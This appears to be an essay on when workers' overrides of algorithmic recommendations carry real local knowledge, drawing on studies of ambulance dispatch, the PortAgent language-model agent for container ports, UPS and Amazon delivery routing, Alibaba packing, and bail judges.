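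Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007) tested this with a year of London's records in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*. They took calls that the protocol had placed at the Charlie level and compared those that staff had left there with those that staff had raised to Delta, the next level. They did the same for calls raised from Delta to Echo, the highest. If staff were picking out sicker patients, the calls they raised should have had worse outcomes, which the researchers measured by whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and whether the paramedics drove to hospital on blue lights.

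Calls that were raised did not differ significantly from calls left unchanged in either blue-light journeys or cardiac arrests. For calls raised from Charlie to Delta, the odds of a blue-light journey were 0.89 times those of unchanged calls, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 2.33. For calls raised from Delta to Echo, the ratio was 1.17, with an interval of 0 to 7.12. The estimates for cardiac arrest were even less precise, with upper confidence limits of 41 and 70.

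Clawson and colleagues conclude that the protocol is more accurate than the judgement of individual staff, but their data support a weaker claim. They found no sign that call handlers could spot the sicker patients, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that staff could have been fairly good at it or rather bad. Clawson's work for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the protocol, is another reason to want the result independently replicated.

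Research on cardiac arrest provides better support for protocols, because the important questions are few and well known. Call handlers need to find out whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, reports that not following the protocol is one of the main reasons call handlers miss an arrest, and that some never ask about breathing. Checklists are good at preventing such omissions.

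A protocol does not guarantee accuracy, though. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* describes a Swedish simulation in which 53 call handlers took calls from people trained to act as patients. The handlers gave the right priority to 54% of calls with the existing protocol and 48% with a newly developed one. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a review of 18 studies, rates the overall evidence on such systems as low or very low in quality. Only one of those studies followed calls forward in time instead of looking back through records.

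### A randomised trial in Sweden

The best test so far of a computer against dispatch staff ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024. It covered a common situation in which one ambulance comes free while two or more patients are waiting, none of them in immediate danger. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,245 such situations to two groups. The dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score in only one group. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then decided.

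The score came from a machine-learning model trained on past calls. It estimated the chance of four outcomes and combined them as

risk = 4a + 2b + c + d

where a is an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, b is a journey to hospital with lights and sirens, c is treatment by the crew, and d is admission to hospital or death. Well over half of the model's 2,367 inputs were words and pairs of words from the notes that staff typed during calls, so it relied heavily on what the nurses had noticed and written down.

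The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose pulse, breathing and other vital signs later proved to be worst, or tied for worst. The results were:

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By staff without the score | 62.5% |
| By staff who could see the score | 68.3% |
| By always following the score (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

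Staff without the score did only 6.8 percentage points better than chance. Those who could see it followed it 81% of the time. The last two rows can differ only in the remaining 19% of cases, so the model's choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than the staff's in those cases. Staff were almost as likely to depart from the model's high-confidence choices as from its low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence choices were correct much more often.

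The result is fragile. The trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations, and the p-value of 0.047 is so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that a different random seed for filling in missing data can push it over. The researchers had not planned in advance to calculate the figure for always following the score.

The trial's exclusions are just as important for the question of local knowledge. Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to exclude any case that should be decided by something other than medical risk, such as when one patient was much closer to the free ambulance, lying outdoors in the cold, or already with a nurse. Spangler and colleagues therefore compared the model with staff only after the staff had removed the cases that depended on local facts. A service that used the score to decide every case would be applying it in situations the trial never tested.

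### Learning dispatchers' rules from their past choices

Records of earlier decisions can supply some of what dispatchers know. *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation*, a study of one Dutch region, started from researchers' usual assumption that dispatchers send the closest idle ambulance. It then fitted a decision tree to records of what dispatchers had actually done. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a choice, so people can read it, and the study used it to write a more realistic dispatch rule.

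They put this rule into a computer simulation and tried two additions, redispatching and re-evaluation, which both let a dispatcher reconsider an assignment after making it. In the simulation, the share of highly urgent calls that an ambulance reached on time rose by 0.77 percentage points. The region would have needed seven more ambulance shifts a week to get the same gain.

So some expertise that looks like intuition leaves a pattern that software can find and then improve on. But a decision tree can only use information in the records. It could learn that dispatchers avoid crews near the end of a shift, but would have trouble learning that they spare crews who have just seen a child die, unless someone had logged it. It also reproduces whatever dispatchers did often, whether or not they were right.

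### An agent for container ports

Language-model agents have revived the hope of doing without local experts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PortAgent*, describe an agent that sets up vehicle control for automated container ports. Engineers usually spend hours or days adapting the software to each port's layout and rules. PortAgent uses one language model in four roles to look up a worked example, plan a mathematical model of the port, write the program and correct it if it fails to run. The researchers say that this removes the need for port operations specialists.

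They tested it on a map of a port with 20 junctions and 30 driverless vehicles. The program had to find the routes with the shortest total length, that is, to minimise

Σ dᵢⱼ xᵥᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the length of the road from junction i to junction j, and xᵥᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle v uses that road and 0 if it does not. Each test added one local rule. A road was closed, or a tall vehicle could not pass under a low bridge, or a dangerous load had to follow a set route. The agent got 42 of 45 tests right and took about 83 seconds on average.

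In every test, the researchers gave the agent the rule. One prompt told it that vehicle 4 was too tall for the bridge between junctions 5 and 6. Once the agent has that sentence, the rule takes one short line:

x₄,₅,₆ = x₄,₆,₅ = 0

The researchers wrote each rule in three styles, as a technician, an engineer and a scientist might put it, and found no significant difference in the results. The person giving the instructions therefore doesn't need to know any mathematics, but still has to know about the bridge. PortAgent may well replace the specialist who turns rules into equations, but the tests could not show whether it can replace the person who knows the rules.

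The agent's checking has the same gap. It fixes programs that crash, but a program that leaves out the bridge runs without error and sends the vehicle into it. All three failures in the tests produced no error message. In one, the agent kept a vehicle on the safe route for its whole journey when only part of the journey required it. The researchers caught these errors because an expert had already worked out the right answer to every test, and a port that had let its experts go would not have those answers. The tests also didn't require the agent to choose which vehicle to send, the decision that occupies ambulance dispatchers most, because each job already had a vehicle assigned.

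### Which decisions need the dispatcher

Dispatchers have the clearest advantage when they know things that the system records badly or late. They hear from a crew that it is free, that a road is blocked or that its last job was terrible. Better tracking and traffic data have presumably reduced this advantage since 1992. It will last longest for facts about people, such as how tired a crew is, which services may have good reasons not to record. But software with accurate data may come to keep a region covered better than people do, because this is a calculation that compares many vehicles and likely calls at once.

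Staff have no such advantage when they judge over the phone how ill someone is. The computer gets its answers and notes from the same conversation, and a protocol or model will use them more consistently. Staff may also learn less from experience in making these judgments. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong side of a motorway soon hears about it from the crew, but someone who misjudges a patient's illness may never find out. In the Swedish trial, staff working without the score got no better at choosing in almost four years.

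The trial's procedure is a practical way to use both the dispatcher and the model. The dispatcher first takes out the cases that depend on something local, and the model ranks the rest. The hospital could run its loading dock the same way. A porter would block off the mornings when oxygen is delivered, and the agent would then fill the other slots.

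## What drivers and packers change in an algorithm's plan

Ambulance dispatchers can correct a plan while talking to the people who carry it out, but delivery drivers and warehouse packers usually change theirs alone, after software has told them what to do. Such a change is an override, a worker's departure from what an algorithm or agent recommended. Delivery firms record thousands of routes, so researchers can compare the route a driver took with the one a computer would have chosen, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same comparison.

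### How software plans a route

A route optimiser starts with a list of stops, the travel times between every pair of them, and an objective, usually to minimise the total time. Like PortAgent with its port vehicles, it adds up the legs of a route and looks for the smallest total, but here the van must visit every stop exactly once. This is the travelling salesman problem. A van with 148 stops could visit them in more than 10²⁵⁸ orders, so no program tries them all. Most programs start with some order and keep making small changes that shorten the route.

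Computers have become extremely good at finding the fastest route. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022) describes a program that, given one second per route on a laptop, came on average within half a second of the shortest possible travel time. A driver who improves on such a route knows something that the table of travel times or the program's objective leaves out.

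The table of travel times may give two minutes between a pharmacy and the flats next door. If one parking space serves both, the driver can park once and walk. If the entrance to the flats is round the back behind a locked gate, the second delivery may take ten minutes. When Amazon announced a contest on this problem, it said its drivers know which roads are hard to drive, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together (quoted by Cook and colleagues). *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) adds that drivers may avoid school streets in the morning and visit offices when someone is likely to be in.

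Most of these facts could be put into words, but nobody has recorded them. The difficulty is finding out what they are. Once somebody has stated one, it is easy to use, like the low bridge in the PortAgent tests. It can be entered as a longer time in the table, a limit on arrival times or a penalty in the objective.

### What UPS had to add

The parcel company UPS spent about ten years on that problem. Its routing system, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), gives each driver an order of stops for the day. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by the people who built ORION, acknowledges that their first version failed.

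Before ORION, UPS engineers drew up a "base route" for each area, which put all its streets in a fixed order and stayed in use for two years or more. They aimed to keep travel short, reach businesses early in the day and avoid congestion. Drivers followed it roughly, and UPS taught them to use their own judgement when a street had no parcels that day or a parcel had a deadline.

The first version of ORION ignored the base route and solved the textbook problem, with time limits for urgent parcels. A team followed its routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day and did not account for how the van had been loaded, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels. The routes put business deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting from those businesses. The maps put some customers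 in the wrong place. Drivers who kept to a regular pattern had been able to avoid passing a school as the children came out, but the new routes made that impossible. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or drop it.

The team then had to find out what a good route was. UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules on the subject. Engineers and mathematicians argued until the work came to a standstill, then spent months building routes by hand from many days of data on a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They decided to put the base route back. From past deliveries, they worked out the range of positions in which each customer usually came. One customer might be the third stop on a quiet day and the tenth on a busy one. The new version could go outside that range, but at a cost:

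total cost = travel + waiting + lateness + Σ (aᵢeᵢ + bᵢlᵢ)

Here eᵢ is how many places customer i comes before the start of the usual range, lᵢ is how many places after the end of it, and aᵢ and bᵢ set the penalty for each place. If the customer's range is third to tenth and the program puts him fourteenth, lᵢ is 4. The team also made the program avoid left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, because both are likely to cause accidents.

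Consistency became a goal because it helped loaders put parcels in the right order, helped drivers find them and kept customers' delivery times familiar. The engineers who drew the base route had allowed for traffic and business hours, and drivers had fitted their own habits around it, so keeping each customer near the usual position probably also let ORION meet many local constraints without a rule for any of them.

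The same method can preserve mistakes, so ORION could depart from the base route when the saving was large enough. Halfway through a demonstration ride in 2007, a UPS vice president asked whether "we have been telling our drivers to do the wrong thing" for years. Holland and colleagues report that ORION's adjustments to the base route are, on average, better than the drivers' own. In one example, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's, largely because it visited two neighbourhoods once each instead of twice.

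The maps took even more work. Commercial ones were not precise enough, so UPS bought one and corrected it with GPS data from drivers' handheld computers and vans, which showed where each delivery took place, which way the van went and where it parked. This added much of what regular drivers knew about a street to the map without anyone interviewing them. Even so, staff needed an average of six days to prepare each route, including some training, down from an early estimate of 17. If the average held for all 55,000 US drivers, UPS spent about 330,000 working days preparing routes for a program that does one job at one company.

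UPS expected ORION to save 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year. These are the company's own figures, though a finance unit outside the project checked them. Drivers got ORION along with training and corrected maps, so the figures do not show how much of the saving came from the order of stops alone. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than ORION, sometimes because its data are incomplete, and that it misses things a person would easily notice.

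In 2019, UPS added turn-by-turn navigation that guides drivers to the exact delivery or collection point, including loading docks that are not visible from the street. A driver who has been there before needs only the street address, but a newcomer can reach the right building and still not find the dock. Mapping the dock gives newcomers the same information, though the map will be out of date if the customer moves the dock.

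### Learning from the routes drivers took

UPS discovered its missing constraints through months of trial and argument. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge to find out whether software could infer such constraints from past routes. It attracted 2,285 participants. Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 US depots, with an average of 148 stops each, and included the order in which the driver had visited the stops. It kept back 3,072 other routes for the final test. Contestants had to predict the order a driver would choose, and closer predictions scored better, even if another route was faster.

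Cook and colleagues, who won, began by computing the fastest routes for 1,107 sets of stops. In each set, the driver had delivered every parcel and Amazon had rated the driver's route "High" quality, without disclosing why. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer than the fastest ones, adding about 23 minutes to three hours of driving. Since Amazon considered the drivers' routes good, Cook and colleagues treated the extra time as a sign of constraints they could not see, and tried to infer them.

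One team noticed that drivers usually finished all the stops in one of Amazon's delivery zones before going on to the next. Their routing program could enforce this with a penalty. It changed a route only if doing so shortened the travel time and did not increase the penalties. To order the zones in a new route, the program looked for a past route from the same depot that shared as many zones as possible with the new one, giving more weight to routes that Amazon had rated highly. If the earlier driver had visited zone A before zone B, the program tried to do the same.

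Finally, they found patterns in the zone codes. On one route, the driver went through zones 1D, 2D and 3D, then 3C, 2C and 1C, then 1B and 2B, as someone might mow a lawn in strips. (The full codes are longer.) The program learned to prefer such sequences. Each step brought its predictions closer to what drivers had done on the 1,107 routes, where a score of 0 is a perfect match:

| How the program ordered the stops | Score |
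|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| By the shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| One zone at a time | 0.049 |
| One zone at a time, with zone order from a similar past route | 0.032 |
| The same, with patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |
| In the driver's actual order of zones, which nobody would know in advance | 0.005 |

In the contest itself, an earlier version scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, and the runner-up scored 0.0353.

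The last row of the table shows that almost everything the score could measure concerned the order of neighbourhoods. Once the program had that order, taking the fastest path within each neighbourhood nearly reproduced the driver's route. Knowledge about particular doors and parking spaces had little visible effect on the score. Cook and colleagues could not look for it directly, because the same streets and stops seldom appeared in more than one route.

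The zone patterns may come from Amazon's planning rather than from the drivers. The drivers started from routes suggested by Amazon's software, and Amazon did not release those suggestions. Amazon also defined the zones. Drivers might finish one zone at a time because they find it easier, because the warehouse loads the van that way, or because they are following the suggested route. Cook and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of what their method recovers is drivers' behaviour and how much is Amazon's planning.

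Some parcels had a recorded time window for delivery, but these windows were a poor guide to what drivers did. By the researchers' estimates, drivers missed 647 windows on the 1,107 routes, only slightly fewer than the roughly 670 to 695 missed by routes that ignored the windows. When the researchers added the windows to their best set of rules, its predictions got worse. An agent that read only Amazon's records might have treated the windows as firm limits.

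### Recovering costs and rules together

In August 2026, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, returned to the same data with a more general method. Ordinary optimisation starts with costs and finds the best decision. Inverse optimisation starts with decisions that people made and looks for costs that would make those decisions the best ones, or nearly so. Holani and colleagues also let the method learn rules, and gave the cost of going from zone i to zone j as

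cᵢⱼ = θᵢⱼ − Σₖ Pₖ Mᵢⱼₖ

where θᵢⱼ is a basic cost that starts out as the distance, Mᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the move obeys rule k and 0 if it does not, and Pₖ is the reward for obeying that rule. The program guesses the costs and rewards and searches for a route that would be cheaper than the driver's. If it finds one, it adjusts its guesses to reduce the driver's apparent loss, then searches again.

An artificial test shows why the rules matter. The researchers invented a production planner who wanted the highest return but never made more than five products at one factory. A version of the learning method that could learn only the planner's priorities gave equal weight to return, profit per unit and volume, and so learned nothing useful. A version that could also choose among limits of one to fifteen products per factory identified the limit of five and gave return the most weight.

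On the Amazon test routes, using distance alone gave a score of 0.0632, where lower is better. Learning the costs reduced it to 0.0571, learning two rules instead gave 0.0573, and learning the costs and rules together gave 0.0533, still more than twice the winning score from 2021. But people can read what the method has learned, including how strongly each rule applies, so a manager could show the list to a driver and ask whether it is right.

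But the program can choose only among rules that somebody has proposed. The production test worked because five was one of the proposed limits. For Amazon, the researchers proposed ways of grouping zones by parts of their codes, and the program kept two rules that require drivers to finish one group before starting the next. It would not have found a rule about avoiding a school at three o'clock, because none of the proposed rules involved schools or times. The researchers describe the aim as capturing experts' judgement, but these two rules may have come from Amazon's planners, for the reason Cook and colleagues give.

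### Why packers choose a different box

Research on packing at the Chinese retailer Alibaba avoids this problem because it compares the software's instructions with what workers did. The software chose a box for each order and specified which items to put in it and in what sequence, to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time.

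Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution because of information the software lacks. For example, the software might treat a padded jacket as a solid block and specify a large box, but the worker can see that the jacket folds and uses a smaller one. In a complexity deviation, the instructions would work, but the worker is unable or unwilling to follow them exactly. If nine items fit a box in only one arrangement, a worker may use a bigger box to avoid working it out.

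Only the first reason involves better knowledge of the items, but the second can also be reasonable, because a packing that saves cardboard can waste a worker's time. The original software was designed to fill boxes, so Sun and colleagues wrote a new version that used machine learning to predict when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand.

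The researchers tested the new software by randomly assigning orders to it or to the old software. According to a summary by Van Mieghem, one of the researchers, the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Among packages the model had flagged as likely to cause trouble, the new software reduced the share that workers switched to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

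Alibaba's packers worked faster when the software recommended the larger box they preferred for some packages. Because the researchers assigned orders at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of past routes. Larger boxes use more material, however, so the result does not show that they were better in every respect. Packers using the new version also still switched boxes about four fifths as often as those using the original.

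The new software can predict when a worker will switch boxes without identifying the reason, so a firm that only predicts overrides may reduce them without learning what its workers knew. For example, if a worker keeps changing boxes because the database has the wrong size for a kettle, the software can learn to suggest a larger box for orders with that kettle. Correcting the size in the database would also help the people who plan shelves and vans.

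### Couriers in Shanghai

The strongest evidence that drivers often make routes worse comes from about 1.4 million deliveries by couriers for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops from six months of Shanghai records. At each stop, they calculated the fastest order for the remaining deliveries and checked whether the courier went to the next stop in that order.

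Couriers chose the computed next stop 47% of the time. They chose it in 65% of cases with two parcels left, but in fewer than 30% with 14 or more. They strongly favored the nearest stop, even when going there first would make the rest of the route longer. The median route took an estimated 54% longer than the computed one. The average was higher, at 91%, because some routes were very slow.

Those very bad routes explain most of the difference between newer and more experienced couriers, so experience seems to prevent very slow routes more than it speeds up ordinary ones. Couriers who had worked for 11 days or fewer took an average of 2.25 times the computed time and the others took 1.83 times, but the medians were almost the same, at 1.55 and 1.54. The slowest 1% of newer couriers' routes took at least 8.6 times the computed time, compared with at least 4.4 times for experienced couriers.

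These departures are not strictly overrides, because the couriers may never have seen the computed route or any other recommended route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul do not know what navigation tools the couriers had. The comparison also depends on whether the computed route would have been faster, and nobody drove it to check.

The researchers trained a model to predict a courier's speed from location, hour and day of the week, and divided the distance by that speed. The speeds accounted for time spent handing over parcels, so the model could learn that deliveries in a district of tall buildings are slow, or that a main road is slow at six in the evening. It had no information about the customers or the parcels. If a courier went out of his way because a shop opened at ten, or to drop off a heavy box first, the study would count only the extra travel.

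Another problem is that the model learned its speeds from trips that couriers had chosen to make. If experienced couriers avoid a lane when a school closes, the data will contain few slow trips through it, and the model may estimate its speed from quieter hours or nearby streets. The lane then looks fast, and the optimiser sends couriers down it. An optimiser also tends to pick trips whose times the model has underestimated, because they look faster than they are. The couriers' real journeys took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted for the same routes, and the computed routes would probably have overrun too.

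Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul address part of this. If couriers took longer routes to escape traffic jams, those routes should have gone faster than predicted, but the researchers found no such relationship. This is good evidence that traffic was not the main reason. It is little help in judging whether opening hours or heavy boxes mattered, because a courier who allows for those does not drive faster.

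The pattern of the couriers' choices is harder to explain by local knowledge. Couriers favored the nearest stop more strongly when more stops remained and the problem was harder to work out, as they would if they were simplifying. Experienced couriers were slightly more likely to choose the computed stop and gave less weight to distance. If hidden constraints explained most departures, these couriers should have departed more often, because they know more of the constraints. Much of the extra time therefore seems to come from a habit of taking the easy next step, though the 54% does not measure how much time couriers wasted.

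Amazon's drivers also took longer routes than the computed ones, and Cook and colleagues treated the difference as evidence of missing constraints. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul treated the gap in Shanghai as evidence of poor choices. Both interpretations are reasonable, because Amazon had rated its drivers' routes as good and the gap in Shanghai was much larger. But hidden knowledge and bad habits both make a route longer than the computed one, so length alone cannot distinguish them.

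### When a courier follows the app

Even a courier who follows the recommended route may know a better one. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (September 2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 food couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms. The couriers knew about blocked roads, awkward buildings and local shortcuts. The platforms had a wider view, including how they grouped and assigned orders across couriers, but did not share it with them. A courier could therefore make a sensible choice for one street without being able to tell how it would affect orders elsewhere.

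The couriers also had to think about how their movements looked to customers, who follow them as a dot on a map. Many customers told the researchers that they took a stationary dot or an indirect route as laziness or cheating, and their complaints can cost a courier money. One courier said he often followed the app's route even though he knew faster shortcuts, because the shortcuts went through places without a phone signal and he would vanish from the customer's map. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its status on the screen was more likely to provoke a complaint.

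The study has no route data, so it cannot show how common this is or how much time couriers lose to it, and couriers may have played down practices that break the rules. Still, their accounts point to a problem for any firm that learns constraints from past routes, as the Amazon contestants did. Software trained on these couriers' routes could learn that they avoid the shortcut, but the data would not show that the shortcut was faster or that the couriers knew it.

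## How to tell whether an override carries knowledge

Outcomes, unlike the length of a courier's route, can help to separate knowledge from habit. If a worker knows something that the records leave out, his judgement should distinguish cases that go well from cases that go badly, even when they look identical in the records.

To put this formally, let X be everything the system records about a case, H the worker's judgement of it, and Y the outcome. At the dock, X might be the trailer's length, its carrier, its load and its time slot. H is whether the porter objects to the booking, and Y is whether the delivery fails. If the porter knows nothing useful beyond the records, then

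P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

If someone who already has X can learn more about the chance of failure from the porter's opinion, the porter has information that no program could extract from X, however good the program is. Otherwise, his opinion adds nothing about the chance of failure beyond what X provides.

Comparing the porter's accuracy with the agent's would not show whether the porter's overrides carry knowledge, because a worker can be less accurate overall and still know something the agent doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two factors, only one of which is recorded. An algorithm measures the recorded factor precisely but has no data on the other. An expert sees both, but judges each only as high or low, and not very consistently. The algorithm may be right more often, but the expert is still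 worth consulting because even a rough opinion of the unrecorded factor is information the algorithm lacks.

### Pairing cases that look the same

Alur and colleagues test for this extra information by finding pairs of cases with the same X. For each pair they toss a coin, and on heads they swap the expert's two judgements. If the expert used only X, the swapped judgements should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. They repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled judgements fit at least as well as the real ones.

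Suppose the hospital asks its porters to mark every booking they would reject, but for a trial period goes ahead with all of them. An analyst pairs bookings that match on X. She keeps the pairs in which the porter rejected one booking and accepted the other, and in which exactly one of the two failed, because a swap makes no difference to the rest. She ends up with 200 pairs, and in 140 of them the porter had rejected the booking that failed. If he knew nothing beyond the records, each pair would be a coin toss. She would expect 100, with a standard deviation of

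√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7

so 140 is more than five standard deviations too high. Luck would produce a result like that less than once in ten million trials.

The porter still picked the wrong booking in 60 pairs, and the analyst cannot tell from the count what he knew. The analyst can narrow that down by adding variables to X. If the porter's advantage disappears when the pairs must also match on the previous evening's oxygen gauge reading, an agent with access to the gauge could have done as well.

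Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut at three US hospitals. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with a standard risk score based on nine facts about each patient. Admitting only those who scored above 7 would have been the right decision for 79% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. But the doctors were being cautious. They sent home about 1% of the patients who needed to be admitted, and using the cut-off would have meant sending home 27%.

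Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in 2. Chance would give about 22 of each. The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners. But nine facts are a small part of a hospital's records, and a program that read all the records might have found the same information. The measure of who needed a bed also slightly favours the doctors, because it counts urgent hospital treatment, which a patient sent home could get only by coming back.

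An agent that reads every note and log will rarely find two cases that match exactly, and Alur and colleagues concede that their method works poorly when cases have many features. One alternative is to pair cases that the algorithm scored the same. A worker who passes that version of the test adds information that this algorithm lacks, though a better algorithm might already include it.

### When nobody sees the other outcome

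Normally, when a porter turns a trailer away, nobody finds out whether it would have got stuck. The trial period in the example removed this problem, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. Courts see whether released defendants commit crimes but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. An analyst could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same records, but that presupposes that judges used no information beyond the records, which is the point in question.

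Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to avoid this problem in the bail court of a large US city. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. This restriction makes their overrides easier to assess, because a worker with a different aim may look mistaken without being so, like the packer who takes a bigger box to save time.

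For each judge j, the researchers calculated

ΔMⱼ = Mⱼ − Aⱼ

where Mⱼ is the rate of misconduct among the defendants the judge released, and Aⱼ is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk. Holding the share constant means that a judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm gets a zero. A positive number means that the judge's overrides made things worse.

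Aⱼ includes people the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases went more or less at random to whichever judge was on shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the trend to 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant below that score went free. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges doing worse than the algorithm, from 0% to 98%.

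Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The two groups of judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants who looked similar in its data, but they used the rest of the file differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from the officer who had prepared the report. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious crime while on release, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight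 on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges cared more about drug use and ability to pay.

This is strong evidence that overrides can do harm, but bail judges are not a good comparison for porters. They usually decided from a printed report before the hearing, a video call of less than five minutes in which they rarely asked the defendant anything. Most of the information they had that the algorithm lacked was on the same report. A different algorithm may also deserve less deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score for judges, in which seeing the score made no significant difference to their error rates. Judges who worked without the score made fewer errors than they would have made by following the algorithm's recommendations.

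### When the worker changes the outcome

Suppose a porter sees that a long trailer is booked for 7.30 on a morning when oxygen is being delivered. He moves the booking to nine, and the trailer arrives without trouble. The records show that he objected to a booking and nothing went wrong, so his warning looks like a false alarm. His objections will seem less predictive of failures as he gets better at preventing them.

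Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. The data came from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where five specially trained advisers received risk alerts from an algorithm and held 5,269 meetings with students. Students in the programme earned better grades, and more of them had graduated after six years. The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers had helped by using information missing from the university's data.

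After each meeting, advisers recorded their actions from a list of 20, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. The researchers adapted Alur and colleagues' test to check whether each action was still related to students' later grades or persistence after accounting for the data an algorithm would have. Five actions passed, and they made up about two thirds of all the actions advisers took. About one in 20 would pass by chance at the 0.05 threshold the researchers used, so five is more than chance would explain, though any one of them could be a fluke. The advisers' written comments mention money troubles, career plans and family circumstances, which is consistent with their using knowledge from the meetings.

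But an action can pass the test even if the adviser didn't choose it well. If career counselling helped everybody equally and advisers handed it out at random, the students who got it would do better. If advisers could tell who was about to drop out but gave them useless advice, the advice would also be related to the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of what advisers did and what followed cannot, on their own, establish that advisers matched the right help to the right student. An experiment could establish this, for example by sometimes replacing the adviser's choice with a random one from the same list. The two thirds is therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Georgia State was also the only one of 11 institutions in the trial where the programme had a significant benefit, so its advisers may have been unusually good.

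### Overriding for show, and complying for cover

So far H has stood for the worker's judgement, but researchers usually see only what the worker did. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) gives one reason the two may differ. If an algorithm is more accurate than a firm's weaker workers but less accurate than its best ones, ideally only the best would override it. But then every override would mark a worker as one of the best, so the weaker ones would start overriding too. Weitzner shows mathematically that this arrangement can never last, and that weaker workers will sometimes override even when they expect to be wrong. They do it more when the algorithm is less accurate, partly because a mistaken override then hurts them less.

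Weitzner's argument is a theoretical model without data, and it applies only where a manager can see both the recommendation and the worker's choice. In those settings, the average override will seem to reflect less knowledge than the best workers have, because some other workers override the recommendation just to appear informed.

Workers also face other pressures to comply. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results suggest that recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps by shielding them from blame if a defendant reoffends. A test based only on what workers did would miss any knowledge that such pressure kept them from using,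 like the Chinese food couriers' shortcuts.

A firm could reduce both distortions by asking workers for their opinion before they see the recommendation and keeping the answers from whoever decides their pay.

### Better knowledge or a better reading of the records

Even when people correct a machine, they may be using the same information it has. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate, and from August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch fed the tool wrong data, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the glitch was a rare chance to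 see how they would respond to them.

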